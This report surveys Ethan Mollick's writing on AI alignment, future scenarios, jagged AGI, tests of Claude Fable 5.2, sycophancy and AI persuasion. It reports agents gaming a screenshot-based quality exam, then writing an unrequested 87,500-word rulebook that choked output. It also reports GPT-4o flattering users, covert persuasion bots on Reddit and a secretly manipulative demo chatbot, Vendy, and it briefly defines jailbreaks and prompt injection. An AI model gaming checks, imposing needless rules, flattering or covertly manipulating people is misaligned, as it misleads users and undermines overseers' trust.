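# Ethan Mollick's views on AI risk, alignment and the arrival of transformative AI

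## Mollick's four futures for AI and his account of alignment

Ethan Mollick is a professor of management at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, where he studies how artificial intelligence changes work and education. He writes the newsletter One Useful Thing and has published two books on AI. *Co-Intelligence* (2024) is a best-selling guide to working with chatbots. Mollick presents *Co-Existence* (October 2026) as a field guide to "a time before true AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He is neither a computer scientist nor an alignment researcher. Rose (2024) observed in *Learning to Live With AI*, a review for the *Wall Street Journal*, that his authority comes from experimenting widely with new AI programs.

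Mollick's method is to use AI for everything and see where it fails. He repeated this advice in a webinar written up by Knowledge at Wharton, Wharton's business journal. His newsletter's archive, One Useful Thing's *Sitemap* (2024), includes posts on OpenAI's "Strawberry" reasoning model and on Apple's AI. Mollick (2026) recounts in *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence* that he had AI models comment on each chapter of his second book and check his facts, but still read every cited paper himself. AI and Faith's *A Faith-informed Review of Ethan Mollick's "Co-Intelligence"* notes as a limitation that most of the experiments in that book were his own solo trials. Such trials can show that a model is able to do something, but they are weak evidence of how often it succeeds or for which users. Mollick has also worked on controlled research, including a study of consultants described in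 Clark's notes on *Co-Intelligence*. Consultants with AI did better across 118 analyses, but on one task built around misleading data they were right 60 to 70 percent of the time, against 84 percent for those without it.

Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour match what people intend and value. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. AGI has many definitions. According to Clark, Mollick uses it in *Co-Intelligence* to mean AI that is as smart, capable, creative and flexible as a person.

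A language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, and nothing in this stage rewards good conduct. To align the model, developers then add a second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate its answers for accuracy or for violent and sexual content. Training uses these ratings as a reward signal, adjusting the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely.

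### The alignment chapter of *Co-Intelligence*

Mollick begins the chapter, "Aligning the Alien", with the extreme case. Its premise, quoted in Goodreads' *Co-Intelligence Quotes*, is that people have no good reason to expect an AI to share their moral views. He develops it through the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment he credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. (A commenter on *Book Review (mini)*, a short review by a reader concerned with AI safety, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky instead.) In the thought experiment, a system with the goal of making paperclips reaches human-level intelligence. It could then work around the clock to make itself more intelligent, with each gain helping to produce the next, until it became superintelligent. Human bodies contain atoms that could become paperclips, and the goal gives no weight to people, so the system might kill everyone without hating them.

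The argument depends both on the gap between intelligence and ethics and on self-improvement running fast enough, or staying hidden long enough, that nobody corrects the system along the way. Clark records Mollick's further point that a system may not keep its original goals as it learns and changes, so choosing a good goal at the start would not be a sufficient safeguard. A superintelligence that shared human aims could cure diseases and solve other large problems, which is why some people regard building one as humanity's most important task.

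Mollick cites two survey estimates of the danger, according to Boston's chapter-by-chapter review of *Co-Intelligence*. One group of experts put the chance that AI kills at least 10 percent of humans by 2100 at 12 percent, and another put it closer to 2 percent. Rose takes the 12 percent figure from a report in which biosecurity experts gave biological weapons a 3 percent chance of killing as many people.

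Each group's figure is an upper limit on its estimate of extinction by 2100, because extinction would count as killing a tenth of humanity. The estimate itself could be far lower. The question also leaves out a future in which people permanently lose control but few of them die, which is an existential catastrophe under the usual definition. The sixfold gap between the groups suggests that the answer depends heavily on whom one asks. Knowledge at Wharton paraphrases Mollick as calling the prospect "unlikely," which is compatible with either figure.

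About five pages into the chapter, Mollick turns from superintelligence to systems that already existed in 2024, and he discusses those for the rest of the chapter. He writes that a focus on apocalypse "robs most of us of agency and responsibility", in a passage quoted in Dhaka's *Notebook for Co-Intelligence*, a reader's collection of highlights.

Mollick first discusses bias in the training text, which over-represents some people and under-represents others. He points out that it does not even reflect the population of the internet, "let alone the planet". Models then misrepresent the groups that the data left out. Companies also gathered much of the text without asking its authors. According to Wink's (2024) notes, *Living and working with AI*, Mollick says that training on such material may be legal and still be unethical, a distinction he draws throughout the chapter.

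The industry's main remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Mollick finds limited. Raters bring biases of their own. Companies also paid contract workers poorly to read and grade disturbing material, and he says this effort to make AI act ethically strained the companies' own ethics. More fundamentally, RLHF restrains a model without giving it any "particular sense of morality", so people can get around the restraint. In a jailbreak, a user talks the model into breaking its rules, much as a con artist persuades a victim. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page that the model will read for someone else. Mollick doubted in 2024 that developers could ever fully prevent such attacks. He also worried that AI that plans experiments could help amateurs and isolated laboratories investigate things once out of their reach, and could make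 incompetent criminals and terrorists more dangerous.

Mollick thinks responsibility for these risks should not rest with companies or governments alone. Companies have financial reasons to keep building AI and "far fewer incentives" to make it controllable, while regulation will probably lag behind the technology and may stifle good uses. He calls for companies, governments, researchers and civil society to agree on norms together, and for a public educated enough about AI to press for them. In the Wharton webinar he was kinder to the laboratories and said of their concern for safety, "I don't think it's just a fig leaf". The two judgements are compatible, since sincere people can work under bad incentives, but sincerity is a weaker protection than his remark might suggest. He also proposed "fast regulations" in the webinar, meaning that authorities watch closely and act as harms appear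 instead of writing broad rules in advance. That approach suits scams and fakes, where society can survive the first cases and learn from them, but it is much less suited to the paperclip case, which allows no second attempt.

In his review for AI and Faith, Elias Kruger objects that the framing of alignment reduces moral questions to a technical problem. This seems only partly fair, because Mollick counts underpaid raters, authors who weren't asked for permission and the make-up of the training data as alignment issues, and none of those is a technical matter. But he leaves open how an "inclusive process" would settle whose values a model should follow when people disagree.

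The two halves of the chapter, on superintelligence and on today's systems, also pose different problems. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer writes that we have a decent idea of what successful alignment would be for today's systems, but that a superintelligence would be hard even to instruct sensibly, whether or not it would comply. Human feedback works where a rater can tell a good answer from a bad one. Mollick's evidence about bias and jailbreaks shows that the method can fail even under favourable conditions, and it gives little guidance on what would replace it once raters could no longer follow the work.

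### The four scenarios

Mollick sets out four futures in the book's last chapter. They represent his position as of 2024. He has since said, in a post excerpted as *From Co-Intelligence to Autonomous AI*, that he wrote the book about a world of chatbots.

As Good As It Gets is the future in which AI progress stops. Mollick saw little evidence of a technical ceiling. He thought it "slightly more possible" that law or regulation would halt development, but considered a global ban "extremely unlikely" without international agreement. He discussed the scenario anyway because he believed most people and organisations were planning for it. Even with AI frozen at its 2024 level, he expected fabricated material to overwhelm fact-checkers. People might return to established media to judge what was true, or AI might filter out the fakes, though he doubted the filters would work. He thought it much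 more likely that people would split further into tribes, each believing what it liked. He also expected AI to change many tasks at work, especially in well-paid creative and analytical jobs, but mostly to complement the people who held those jobs.

In Slow Growth, AI improves by 10 to 20 percent a year, slowed by training costs, regulation, technical limits or a shortage of good text. Mollick cites an estimate that high-quality training data would run out by 2026. Criminals use AI to imitate the voices of relatives and ask for bail money, but society has time to respond with rules and systems for verifying identity. More industries feel the effects each year, and tasks change more than jobs do. According to a reader's notes on the chapter, titled *Co-Intelligence, Ethan Mollick*, new jobs also outnumber those destroyed. Mollick's main hope here is for science. He cites research finding that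 the pace of invention is falling in every field, partly because newcomers must now master so much before contributing, and he thinks AI could reduce that burden by pointing researchers to promising directions.

In Mollick's Exponential Growth scenario, AI becomes hundreds of times more capable within a decade, possibly because companies use AI to create the next generation of AI software. Every computer system becomes vulnerable to AI hacking, influence campaigns spread everywhere, and new pathogens and chemical weapons become easier to make. Governments have no time to adjust gradually, and they respond to AI-assisted crime with AI-assisted surveillance. This creates a danger of "AI-tocracy", Mollick's term for democracies and dictatorships alike tightening control over their citizens. AI companions relieve loneliness but also create new kinds of isolation. There is less work for people,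 perhaps so little that a shorter week or a universal basic income becomes necessary. Mollick is fairly relaxed about the decline in work, arguing that nobody misses the six-day week of the Victorian factory and that people may come to feel the same about five days in a cubicle.

Mollick writes in the book that "human supremacy ends" in the Machine God future. What would follow is unknowable. Such an AI might solve humanity's problems or find humanity irrelevant, and Mollick says little about which would happen. He thought this outcome improbable, but told the Wharton audience that he included it because there were "enough serious people worried about it".

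In the same webinar, he named the two middle scenarios as the most likely. In a passage Wink quotes, the book describes them as worlds where AI is everywhere "but very much in human control", and the danger is many small catastrophes instead of one large one.

### Speed, sentience and control

Accounts of the fourth scenario disagree about what defines it. Knowledge at Wharton describes it as computers becoming sentient, as do the notes in *Co-Intelligence, Ethan Mollick*. Boston describes machines reaching AGI, and Clark describes them surpassing human intelligence. The scenario may well contain both ideas, but only ability matters to the argument. The paperclip maximiser needs just a goal and the means to pursue it, and a system with no feelings or inner life could end human supremacy. Mollick is careful about the distinction when he writes about existing models. In a passage from March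 2024 that Willison (2025) quotes, he says they have no consciousness or emotions and that calling AI an "alien person" is an analogy that makes it easier to work with. Anyone who reads the fourth scenario as a prediction of sentient machines will find it easier to dismiss than the argument in the alignment chapter justifies.

A larger difficulty is that the scheme sorts futures by two different measures. The first three are defined by how fast AI improves, and the fourth by what AI becomes, so the categories overlap. Slow Growth is itself exponential in the mathematical sense, since 10 to 20 percent a year, compounded, makes AI between 2.6 and 6.2 times as capable after ten years. A 300-fold gain over the same decade needs about 77 percent a year. Capability has no agreed unit, so these percentages are best taken as illustrations. If AGI requires ten times the capability of some starting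 model, growth of 15 percent a year reaches it in about sixteen and a half years, and growth of 77 percent in about four. The growth rate therefore affects when AI reaches human level, but not whether it does.

The middle scenarios could stop short of the last one if progress levelled off below human ability, or if AGI required a discovery that improving present systems will never supply. Mollick does not rely on either possibility. One of his four rules for using AI is to assume that today's model is the worst one you will ever use, and he tells readers to treat its limitations as "transient". In both his third scenario and the paperclip story, AI helps to build better AI. The economist Anton Korinek wrote scenarios for the International Monetary Fund, and in his baseline case AI advances gradually for 20 years and ends as AGI, able to do all human work. That case could fit either Slow Growth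 or The Machine God in Mollick's scheme.

This affects the 2024 ranking. If Exponential Growth is among the most likely futures and can turn into The Machine God, the chance of The Machine God is at least the chance of Exponential Growth multiplied by the chance that it leads to The Machine God. With illustrative values of 50 and 20 percent, that minimum is 10 percent.

The scheme holds up better as a planning aid for the decade or so after 2024. Managers and teachers would need to prepare differently for each of the three growth rates, and AGI in the 2040s would change few of those preparations. Even *Book Review (mini)*, which is critical, calls it useful to lay the main futures side by side. If "most likely" means most likely for now, Mollick's confidence in the middle scenarios is reasonable. But his claim that people stay in control in those scenarios is a separate prediction, which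 no growth rate supports. The claim is least secure in the third scenario, where every computer is open to attack, governments cannot keep pace, and AI is hundreds of times more capable than the models that, by his own account, persuasive people could already talk into breaking their rules.

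## How close to general intelligence Mollick thinks AI has come

Each of the four futures starts from a judgement of how capable AI already is, and Mollick has raised his several times since 2024. He thinks AI's abilities are too uneven to place at a single level.

### The jagged frontier

Mollick explains this in *Co-Existence* (2026) with a map. The harder a task is for a person, the further it lies from the centre, and a wall encloses the tasks that AI does well. The wall is jagged rather than circular because the tasks that are hard for people are not always the ones that are hard for AI. It encloses winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best young mathematicians, but not reliably counting the objects in a picture. Mollick calls the wall the jagged frontier. The name dates from the 2023 experiment with consultants at the Boston Consulting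 Group, which he recalled on unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 523*.

The frontier makes it hard to infer from one success what else a model can do. A person who can draft a first-rate legal brief can also count the chairs in a photograph, but an AI that can do the first may be unable to do the second. Users have to find the frontier by trial, and it keeps moving. One of the book's examples of a task outside the frontier is knowing when to say "I don't know". Mollick handed in his draft in April 2026. By September, he was describing in *The Overhang* (2026) how Claude Fable 5.1, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had rebuilt the novelist Umberto Eco's library in 3D from videos, photographs and catalogues. It identified about 5,000 of the books, put them on virtual shelves with room for 27,000, and marked every book as certain, a guess or unknown. This made the book's example less secure than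 it had been in April, though one project doesn't prove that the weakness has gone.

### From "Jagged AGI" to "almost"

In April 2025 Mollick published *On Jagged AGI*, about OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. He complained that nobody knew how to measure the intelligence of AI systems. The tests were designed for humans, and his own research had found that an AI's scores could change dramatically with the wording of the questions. *Ist ChatGPT o3 schon klüger als wir alle?*, by asator, quotes his observation that the AI often failed one brainteaser yet could solve much harder ones. He wrote "I really don't know" about whether the two models were AGI. He settled on the term "Jagged AGI" for AI that was, in a passage quoted by Willison, "superhuman in enough areas to result in real changes" to work and life, but unreliable enough that human experts often had to find out where it worked.

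His estimates rose during 2026. In June he wrote in *What it feels like to work with Mythos* (2026) that the first Claude Fable was "a very real leap" over every earlier model he had used and would work on a detailed specification for up to a dozen hours. In September he thought the newest models could reliably do weeks of human work with proper guidance.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Mollick's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), published that day, defined AGI as AI "as good as most human experts" at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. By that definition, he called the new model "almost" AGI.

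The definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people. Mollick points out that it also leaves out most jobs, because using a computer is only part of them. The word "most" appears in it twice, so an AI could qualify while losing to 49 percent of experts and being useless at 49 percent of tasks. The definition requires much less than superintelligence, and meeting it would not by itself bring about the Machine God future.

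"Jagged AGI" is a looser term, since Mollick has applied it to both o3 and Fable 5.2, which are far apart in ability. He has also changed what he means by jaggedness. In 2025 it largely meant unreliable answers, but he now says it is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" (false claims stated confidently). His tests of Fable 5.2 give a better idea of where the gaps are.

### The Fable 5.2 tests

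Mollick had access to Fable before its launch. In one test, he asked it to make a game console out of a Codex Micro, a tiny USB keyboard meant for use with ChatGPT that has light-up keys, a knob and a joystick. As far as he could tell, there were no public instructions, so Fable read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and worked out how to colour the keys and read the knob. It wrote six games, including one in which the player cracks a safe by turning the knob, and they worked first time. Mollick reports no problems with the result. The task suited the model, since it was almost entirely coding and it was easy to tell whether the code worked.

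Next he told Fable to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose Prebid Brief, a service that would tell equipment salespeople about park and water projects that local governments were funding or designing but had not yet put out to bid. To produce the first issues, it read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to receive the plan from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester.

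The model estimated its own chance of success at 20 to 40 percent, which remains untested because Mollick asked for a demonstration instead of a launch. He worried that the business would charge customers for something of poor quality. Some of the infrastructure in the plan did not exist yet, and he didn't know how well the model would handle sales and marketing. He suspects that a few hours of human work a week would be enough for a real attempt. Three hours a week would be about forty times what he had asked for.

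The third project was based on a course that W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941, with 6,000 pages of reading and a final exam that his students called "impossible and inhumane". Mollick wanted a fun version that taught people about poetry. Fable built a website with a piece on each of the 35 major works on Auden's list, and annotated the poems with what Auden had written about them elsewhere. Mollick thinks this would have taken people months. He found no major errors when he checked the site himself and with other AI models.

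The first version was a fifteen-week course with tests, accurate but joyless. When Mollick complained, Fable produced a children's game about ringing bells. When asked to explain why a poem's rhythm or word choice mattered, it wrote confident readings that ignored Auden's own views. Each problem took minutes to fix, but Fable had identified none of them itself. Mollick was unsure whether to blame the AI's taste or his own instructions.

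He also asked Fable for original research on an unsolved empirical problem in entrepreneurship. According to 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese news report on his tests, the paper seemed better on first reading than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. But the model responded to every criticism by adding another analysis and never cut anything, so the paper grew to 182 pages. A week before the post, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026) had quoted Mollick calling AI "a superhuman researcher at this point", because it had found errors in the sources for his book. Fable was much better at catching errors than at deciding what to cut from a paper.

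The largest test involved teams of agents, AI systems that carry out many steps towards a goal. Mollick had Fable organise them to build 3D worlds, using a prompt that named artists, programmers and reviewers. The agents drew everything in code. One world is a valley of stitched denim with a mile-long zip opening along it. They made 328 worlds in two days, and by the tenth day a lead agent was running 28 teams at once. Quality was uneven, though, and the teams repeated one another. Three separately built a cyclone of animals, using reindeer, manta rays and storks.

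Mollick told the agents to stop building and polish what they had. They set up an exam in which a new version of a world had to beat the old one in a blind vote by AI judges on 12 fixed screenshots. The teams soon learned to repair whatever appeared in those screenshots. The lead agent banned the practice and tightened the rules, and by the next morning the agents had written an 84-section rulebook that nobody had requested. They added a rule for each new problem and never deleted one. Twelve days later the rulebook had 204 sections and about 87,500 words. Every new world now needed an approved idea, three AI judges and a check of its code against the whole rulebook. That took about a day, and output fell from hundreds of worlds a day to a dozen or so.

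Mollick then brought in another team of Fable agents as consultants. Their report was too long and dense for him to read closely, but output recovered to more than 30 worlds a day and most of the quality checks stayed in place. He accepts that his vague order to "polish" started the trouble. He also says that many people would fail a test of general intelligence if creating bureaucracies counted as failing.

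Nearly every project had agents acting as critics, fact-checkers or judges. They found and fixed faults, but none checked whether the work had become too long or repetitive, or had stopped being fun, so Mollick had to do that himself. He regards knowing when your own work isn't good enough as a large part of being an expert. On that view the gap is serious, because the agents lack a skill his definition requires.

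### How far the verdict holds

Mollick chose these tasks and graded most of them himself. In the live conversation *Ethan Mollick on AI* (Topol and Mollick, 2026), the cardiologist Eric Topol introduced him by stressing that he evaluates models independently and takes no funding from AI companies. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a commentary with the same title as Mollick's post, found the demonstration convincing but could not afford to repeat it, and assumed Mollick was honest. That assumption seems reasonable. The harder problem is that even an honest examiner can't tell from a handful of projects how often the model would do as well on tasks that other people chose.

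Two of the standards he uses are also lower than his definition requires. MBA students and second-year doctoral students are still learning, and work that would impress their professor may be well short of what most experienced founders or researchers produce. The Auden site became good after a professor had rejected the earlier versions, so he deserves some of the credit. Human experts also get feedback from editors and clients, but they usually notice some of the problems first.

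Results are clearer when judging them doesn't depend on taste. Anthropic set 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check step by step. 凤凰网 reports that they finished in 30 hours with almost no human involvement, whereas Anthropic's first formalisation had taken 11 days with researchers guiding it. A proof is finished when it passes the check, but no equivalent check exists for whether a website about poetry is dull, which may be why Mollick found most of the remaining gaps in work of that kind.

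The Remote Labor Index, a test Mollick neither chose nor graded, measures how often evaluators judge an AI agent's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reports that the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

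The index counts whole projects and Mollick's definition counts tasks, so a score of 41.3 percent doesn't by itself support his "almost", even though it is below half. Suppose a project has ten parts, the agent must get all of them right, and its chances on each part are independent. If it does each part to a professional standard 91.5 percent of the time, it will complete about 41 percent of its projects (0.915 to the tenth power). An AI could therefore match experts on most tasks and still fail at most projects. Mollick makes a related point in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026), saying that even where AI is excellent, "small gaps create large needs for humans". His "almost" is fair if the unit is the task. But clients pay for finished projects, and Fable 5.2 still fails at most of those.

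### The pace of progress

The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent took thirteen months. Mollick claims more broadly that AI progress is exponential, with capability doubling at fairly regular intervals.

*The Next Phase of AI* (2026), an extract from Mollick's *Co-Existence*, opens with a forecast made shortly before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Some leading forecasters estimated the year an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, and AI reached that standard sooner than they expected. This is good evidence that well-informed people underestimated progress in mathematics, but weaker evidence about other fields. Mathematics went from one of AI's worst subjects to one of its best, while Mollick still considers AI "quite a bad long-form writer".

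His charts offer broader evidence. The most important one uses data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated the longest task an AI could complete from a single prompt with at least a 50 percent chance of success, measured by how long the task would take a human. Mollick gives four minutes for 2024 and 17 hours for April 2026, a 255-fold increase, or eight doublings. He counts the doublings from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, so each took between four and five months. The eighth added about as much as the first seven together. Because of this growth, he warns organisations against planning around today's tools.

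METR then said that its methods could no longer measure the newest models accurately. Mollick adds that other studies suggest 17 weeks of work or more. At 40 hours a week, that is 680 hours, which would mean more than five further doublings in the six months before his October post. Progress would have had to become about four times faster, so those studies more likely measure something different. METR's own figure is also limited, because an AI at its 50 percent threshold fails half the time and much of what METR tested is software, one of AI's strongest areas. Interviewed in Sana Labs' *Ethan Mollick*, Mollick says that growth has hardly slowed on any scale, which he finds "a little surprising".

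Other charts cover cost and access. The price of one correct answer on a test that regularly stumps graduate students has fallen from 30 cents to 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. About 180 models are now better than GPT-4 was at release, and 19 of them can run on a modern smartphone.

Of Mollick's four futures, Exponential Growth best fits the record since 2024. AI did not stop improving, and METR's measure of task length rose about sixfold a year, while Slow Growth allowed for gains of only 10 to 20 percent a year. Task length may exaggerate the gain in general ability, but even a yearly doubling would be five times the maximum gain under Slow Growth. Employment has changed more slowly. Mollick told Mills that jobs tend to evolve and that "It's not like everything is happening immediately". His 2024 scheme put rapidly improving AI and gradually changing jobs in different futures, but so far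 both have happened together.

### AI that improves AI

Whether this pace continues may depend on how much AI helps build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Mollick suggested it in 2024 as a possible cause of exponential growth, and he and Topol discussed it on 10 November 2026.

Earlier that month METR had published an estimate of the effect at Anthropic. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports METR's finding that the company's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance with code. Since the acceleration accounted for half of the year's progress, AI assistance would account for 40 percent of the total. METR attached "substantial uncertainty" to the estimate. Anthropic, which had commissioned the work, redacted the most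 useful evidence, saying it might help competitors.

A single doubling in the speed of progress is much less than the runaway process in the paperclip story. A runaway would require each improvement to speed up the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research, and comparing one year with earlier ones can't show whether this is happening. But if METR is roughly right, AI is already speeding up its own development, and extrapolating from Mollick's past doublings could underestimate future progress.

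## What Mollick says about flattering chatbots, persuasion and autonomous agents

A model can become more capable without becoming better behaved. Mollick's main example is an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. He wrote about it in *Personality and Persuasion*, a May 2025 post on One Useful Thing, where he also predicted that AI personalities would soon be persuading people everywhere. In 2026 he turned to agents, which make decisions that the person in charge may never see.

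### How chatbots learn to flatter

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. According to Mollick, GPT-4o had been growing more sycophantic for some time before a supposedly small update made the trend obvious. Social media filled with examples of ChatGPT calling terrible ideas genius, and observers worried that it would confirm the delusions of people with mental illness. OpenAI said it had overreacted to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and began to reverse the change. Mollick was struck by how much a minor adjustment had changed the behaviour of a product with millions of users, some of whom reacted as if a friend had started acting strangely. He concluded that the labs were still learning how to make their models behave consistently.

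In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI gave a fuller account in which the thumbs were only part of the cause. The company had combined several changes that each looked good alone, one of which added the thumbs as a new reward signal in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. None of its pre-launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy. A small user trial went well, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and started the release on 24 April, then began a full withdrawal four days later. It promised to let problems of personality or honesty block future launches even when user trials looked good.

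Users' approval therefore influenced both the training of the model and the decision to release it. Testing whether people like a model is unlikely to reveal that it has learned to please them.

Mollick says chatbots across the industry flatter users because people prefer answers that please them, and companies tune their models to score well in ratings and rankings that reflect this preference. His example is LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from competing models and pick the one they prefer. Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick but entered different, private versions of it on the site. When someone asked for a riddle with the answer 3.145, a private version gave a long, chatty reply full of emojis and praise for the question. Its riddle made no sense, yet the tester preferred it to a dull but correct one from Anthropic's Claude.

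One vote proves little by itself, but OpenAI's trial supports the same conclusion. The two companies seem to have had different intentions, since OpenAI calls the flattery a mistake, while Meta chose which versions to enter. Companies that sell AI companions have an even stronger motive to flatter users, because they profit when people talk to their products for hours a day. Mollick does not assume that talking to them is always harmful. He cites research by his colleague Stefano Puntoni, who found that early chatbots could damage mental health but that more recent ones reduce loneliness.

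Mollick had earlier criticised human feedback because raters are biased and users get around a model's restraints. This episode adds another problem, since the people giving feedback may have recognised the better answer and still rewarded the more pleasant one. OpenAI corrected the April update quickly because the flattery was crude enough that users complained. A slower drift towards agreement might never provoke a backlash, and Mollick says such a drift was already under way.

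### From personality to persuasion

Mollick argues that companies able to shape an AI's behavior can also influence people's behavior. He recalls a prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. He first cites a study in which three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect was still present two months later (Mollick says three). A follow-up attributed the success to facts and evidence tailored to each person's beliefs. Mollick concludes from this that an AI can persuade people without having any particular personality.

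He then cites a debate experiment in which, he says, GPT-4 "increased the chance of someone changing their mind by 81.7%" compared with a human debater. This misstates the result. The preprint *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) reports an 81.7 percent increase in the odds that people would agree more with their opponent after the debate. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the chance starts at 50 percent, the odds are 1, and raising them to 1.817 makes the chance about 64 percent. Raising the chance itself by 81.7 percent would make it about 91 percent.

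The published version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), revises the increase to 81.2 percent, meaning that when the AI and the human were not equally persuasive, the AI was more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time (confidence interval roughly 56 to 72 percent). People can also agree somewhat more with an opponent without changing their minds. As Mollick mentions, these figures apply when GPT-4 had personal information about the other debater. Without it, the odds rose only 21.3 percent in the preprint, which could easily have been chance.

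The third study Mollick cites combined persuasion with invented personalities. With approval from a University of Zurich ethics committee, researchers placed bots on a Reddit debate forum without telling its users. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis, counts 34 fake accounts that posted more than 1,500 comments over four months. The bots inferred users' gender, age, ethnicity and politics from their old posts, and some claimed professional authority or described personal traumas. According to the researchers, the bots were more persuasive than 99 percent of the forum's users. Mollick warned that the study had not been published or peer-reviewed, but thought its broad findings agreed with those of the other studies. He bases his claim that personality adds to an AI's persuasive power largely on this study.

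Mollick built Vendy, a chatbot that plays a friendly vending machine, to show what such a persuader might be like. The user wants water, but Vendy secretly aims to sell lemonade. It asks for personal details and uses them to explain warmly why this customer needs a lemonade. Mollick kept it a little cheesy, partly because of OpenAI's restrictions and partly because he was squeamish about making it too persuasive. He did not know whether AIs would become superhuman persuaders, but predicted that "they will be everywhere, and we won't be able to tell". He said society would soon need technological solutions, education and effective government policies, but did not describe any of them.

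### Persuasion in experiments and in elections

A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provided good evidence on the question he had left open. It compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in almost 19,000 text conversations. On a 100-point scale, AI moved people's opinions on British policy 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them. Coaching the debaters with the same AI still left them about 4 points behind. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed.

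In a separate experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

These results support Mollick's forecast about AI's ability to persuade but complicate his explanation. He attributed that ability to facts chosen for the individual, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead mainly to the number of claims it made. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation and the restricted one about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for and against conspiracy theories, and found that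 the models could raise belief as well as lower it. The rational argument that Mollick found in the original conspiracy study therefore does not guarantee that AI will leave people better informed.

The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after one month, so much of the loss may come early.

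People in these experiments had also agreed to the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to Vendy. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, the second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

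The 2026 midterm elections in the United States offer some evidence on AI persuasion outside experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns using AI to exchange text messages with voters, sometimes to persuade them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that 1.7 percent of the voters targeted by one campaign replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is about two or three of every thousand voters targeted. Tadepalli also points out that Republicans bought about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising, yet polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This comparison is weaker evidence, because an advertisement isn't a conversation and many other things affect an election.

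In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) also doubts that AI's advantage holds outside the lab. But Linch warns that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

Personality may matter most in getting people to talk. If that is the main obstacle, a chatbot they enjoy has an advantage over a stranger's text message, regardless of how well it argues. The covert experiment is evidence against a large effect on politics, but its chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, whereas Vendy starts selling at once. Vendy also needs to succeed only once, so it doesn't matter if the effect fades. The charity likewise kept its donations after the donors' enthusiasm wore off. Mollick's forecast therefore looks stronger for sales and fundraising than for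 politics.

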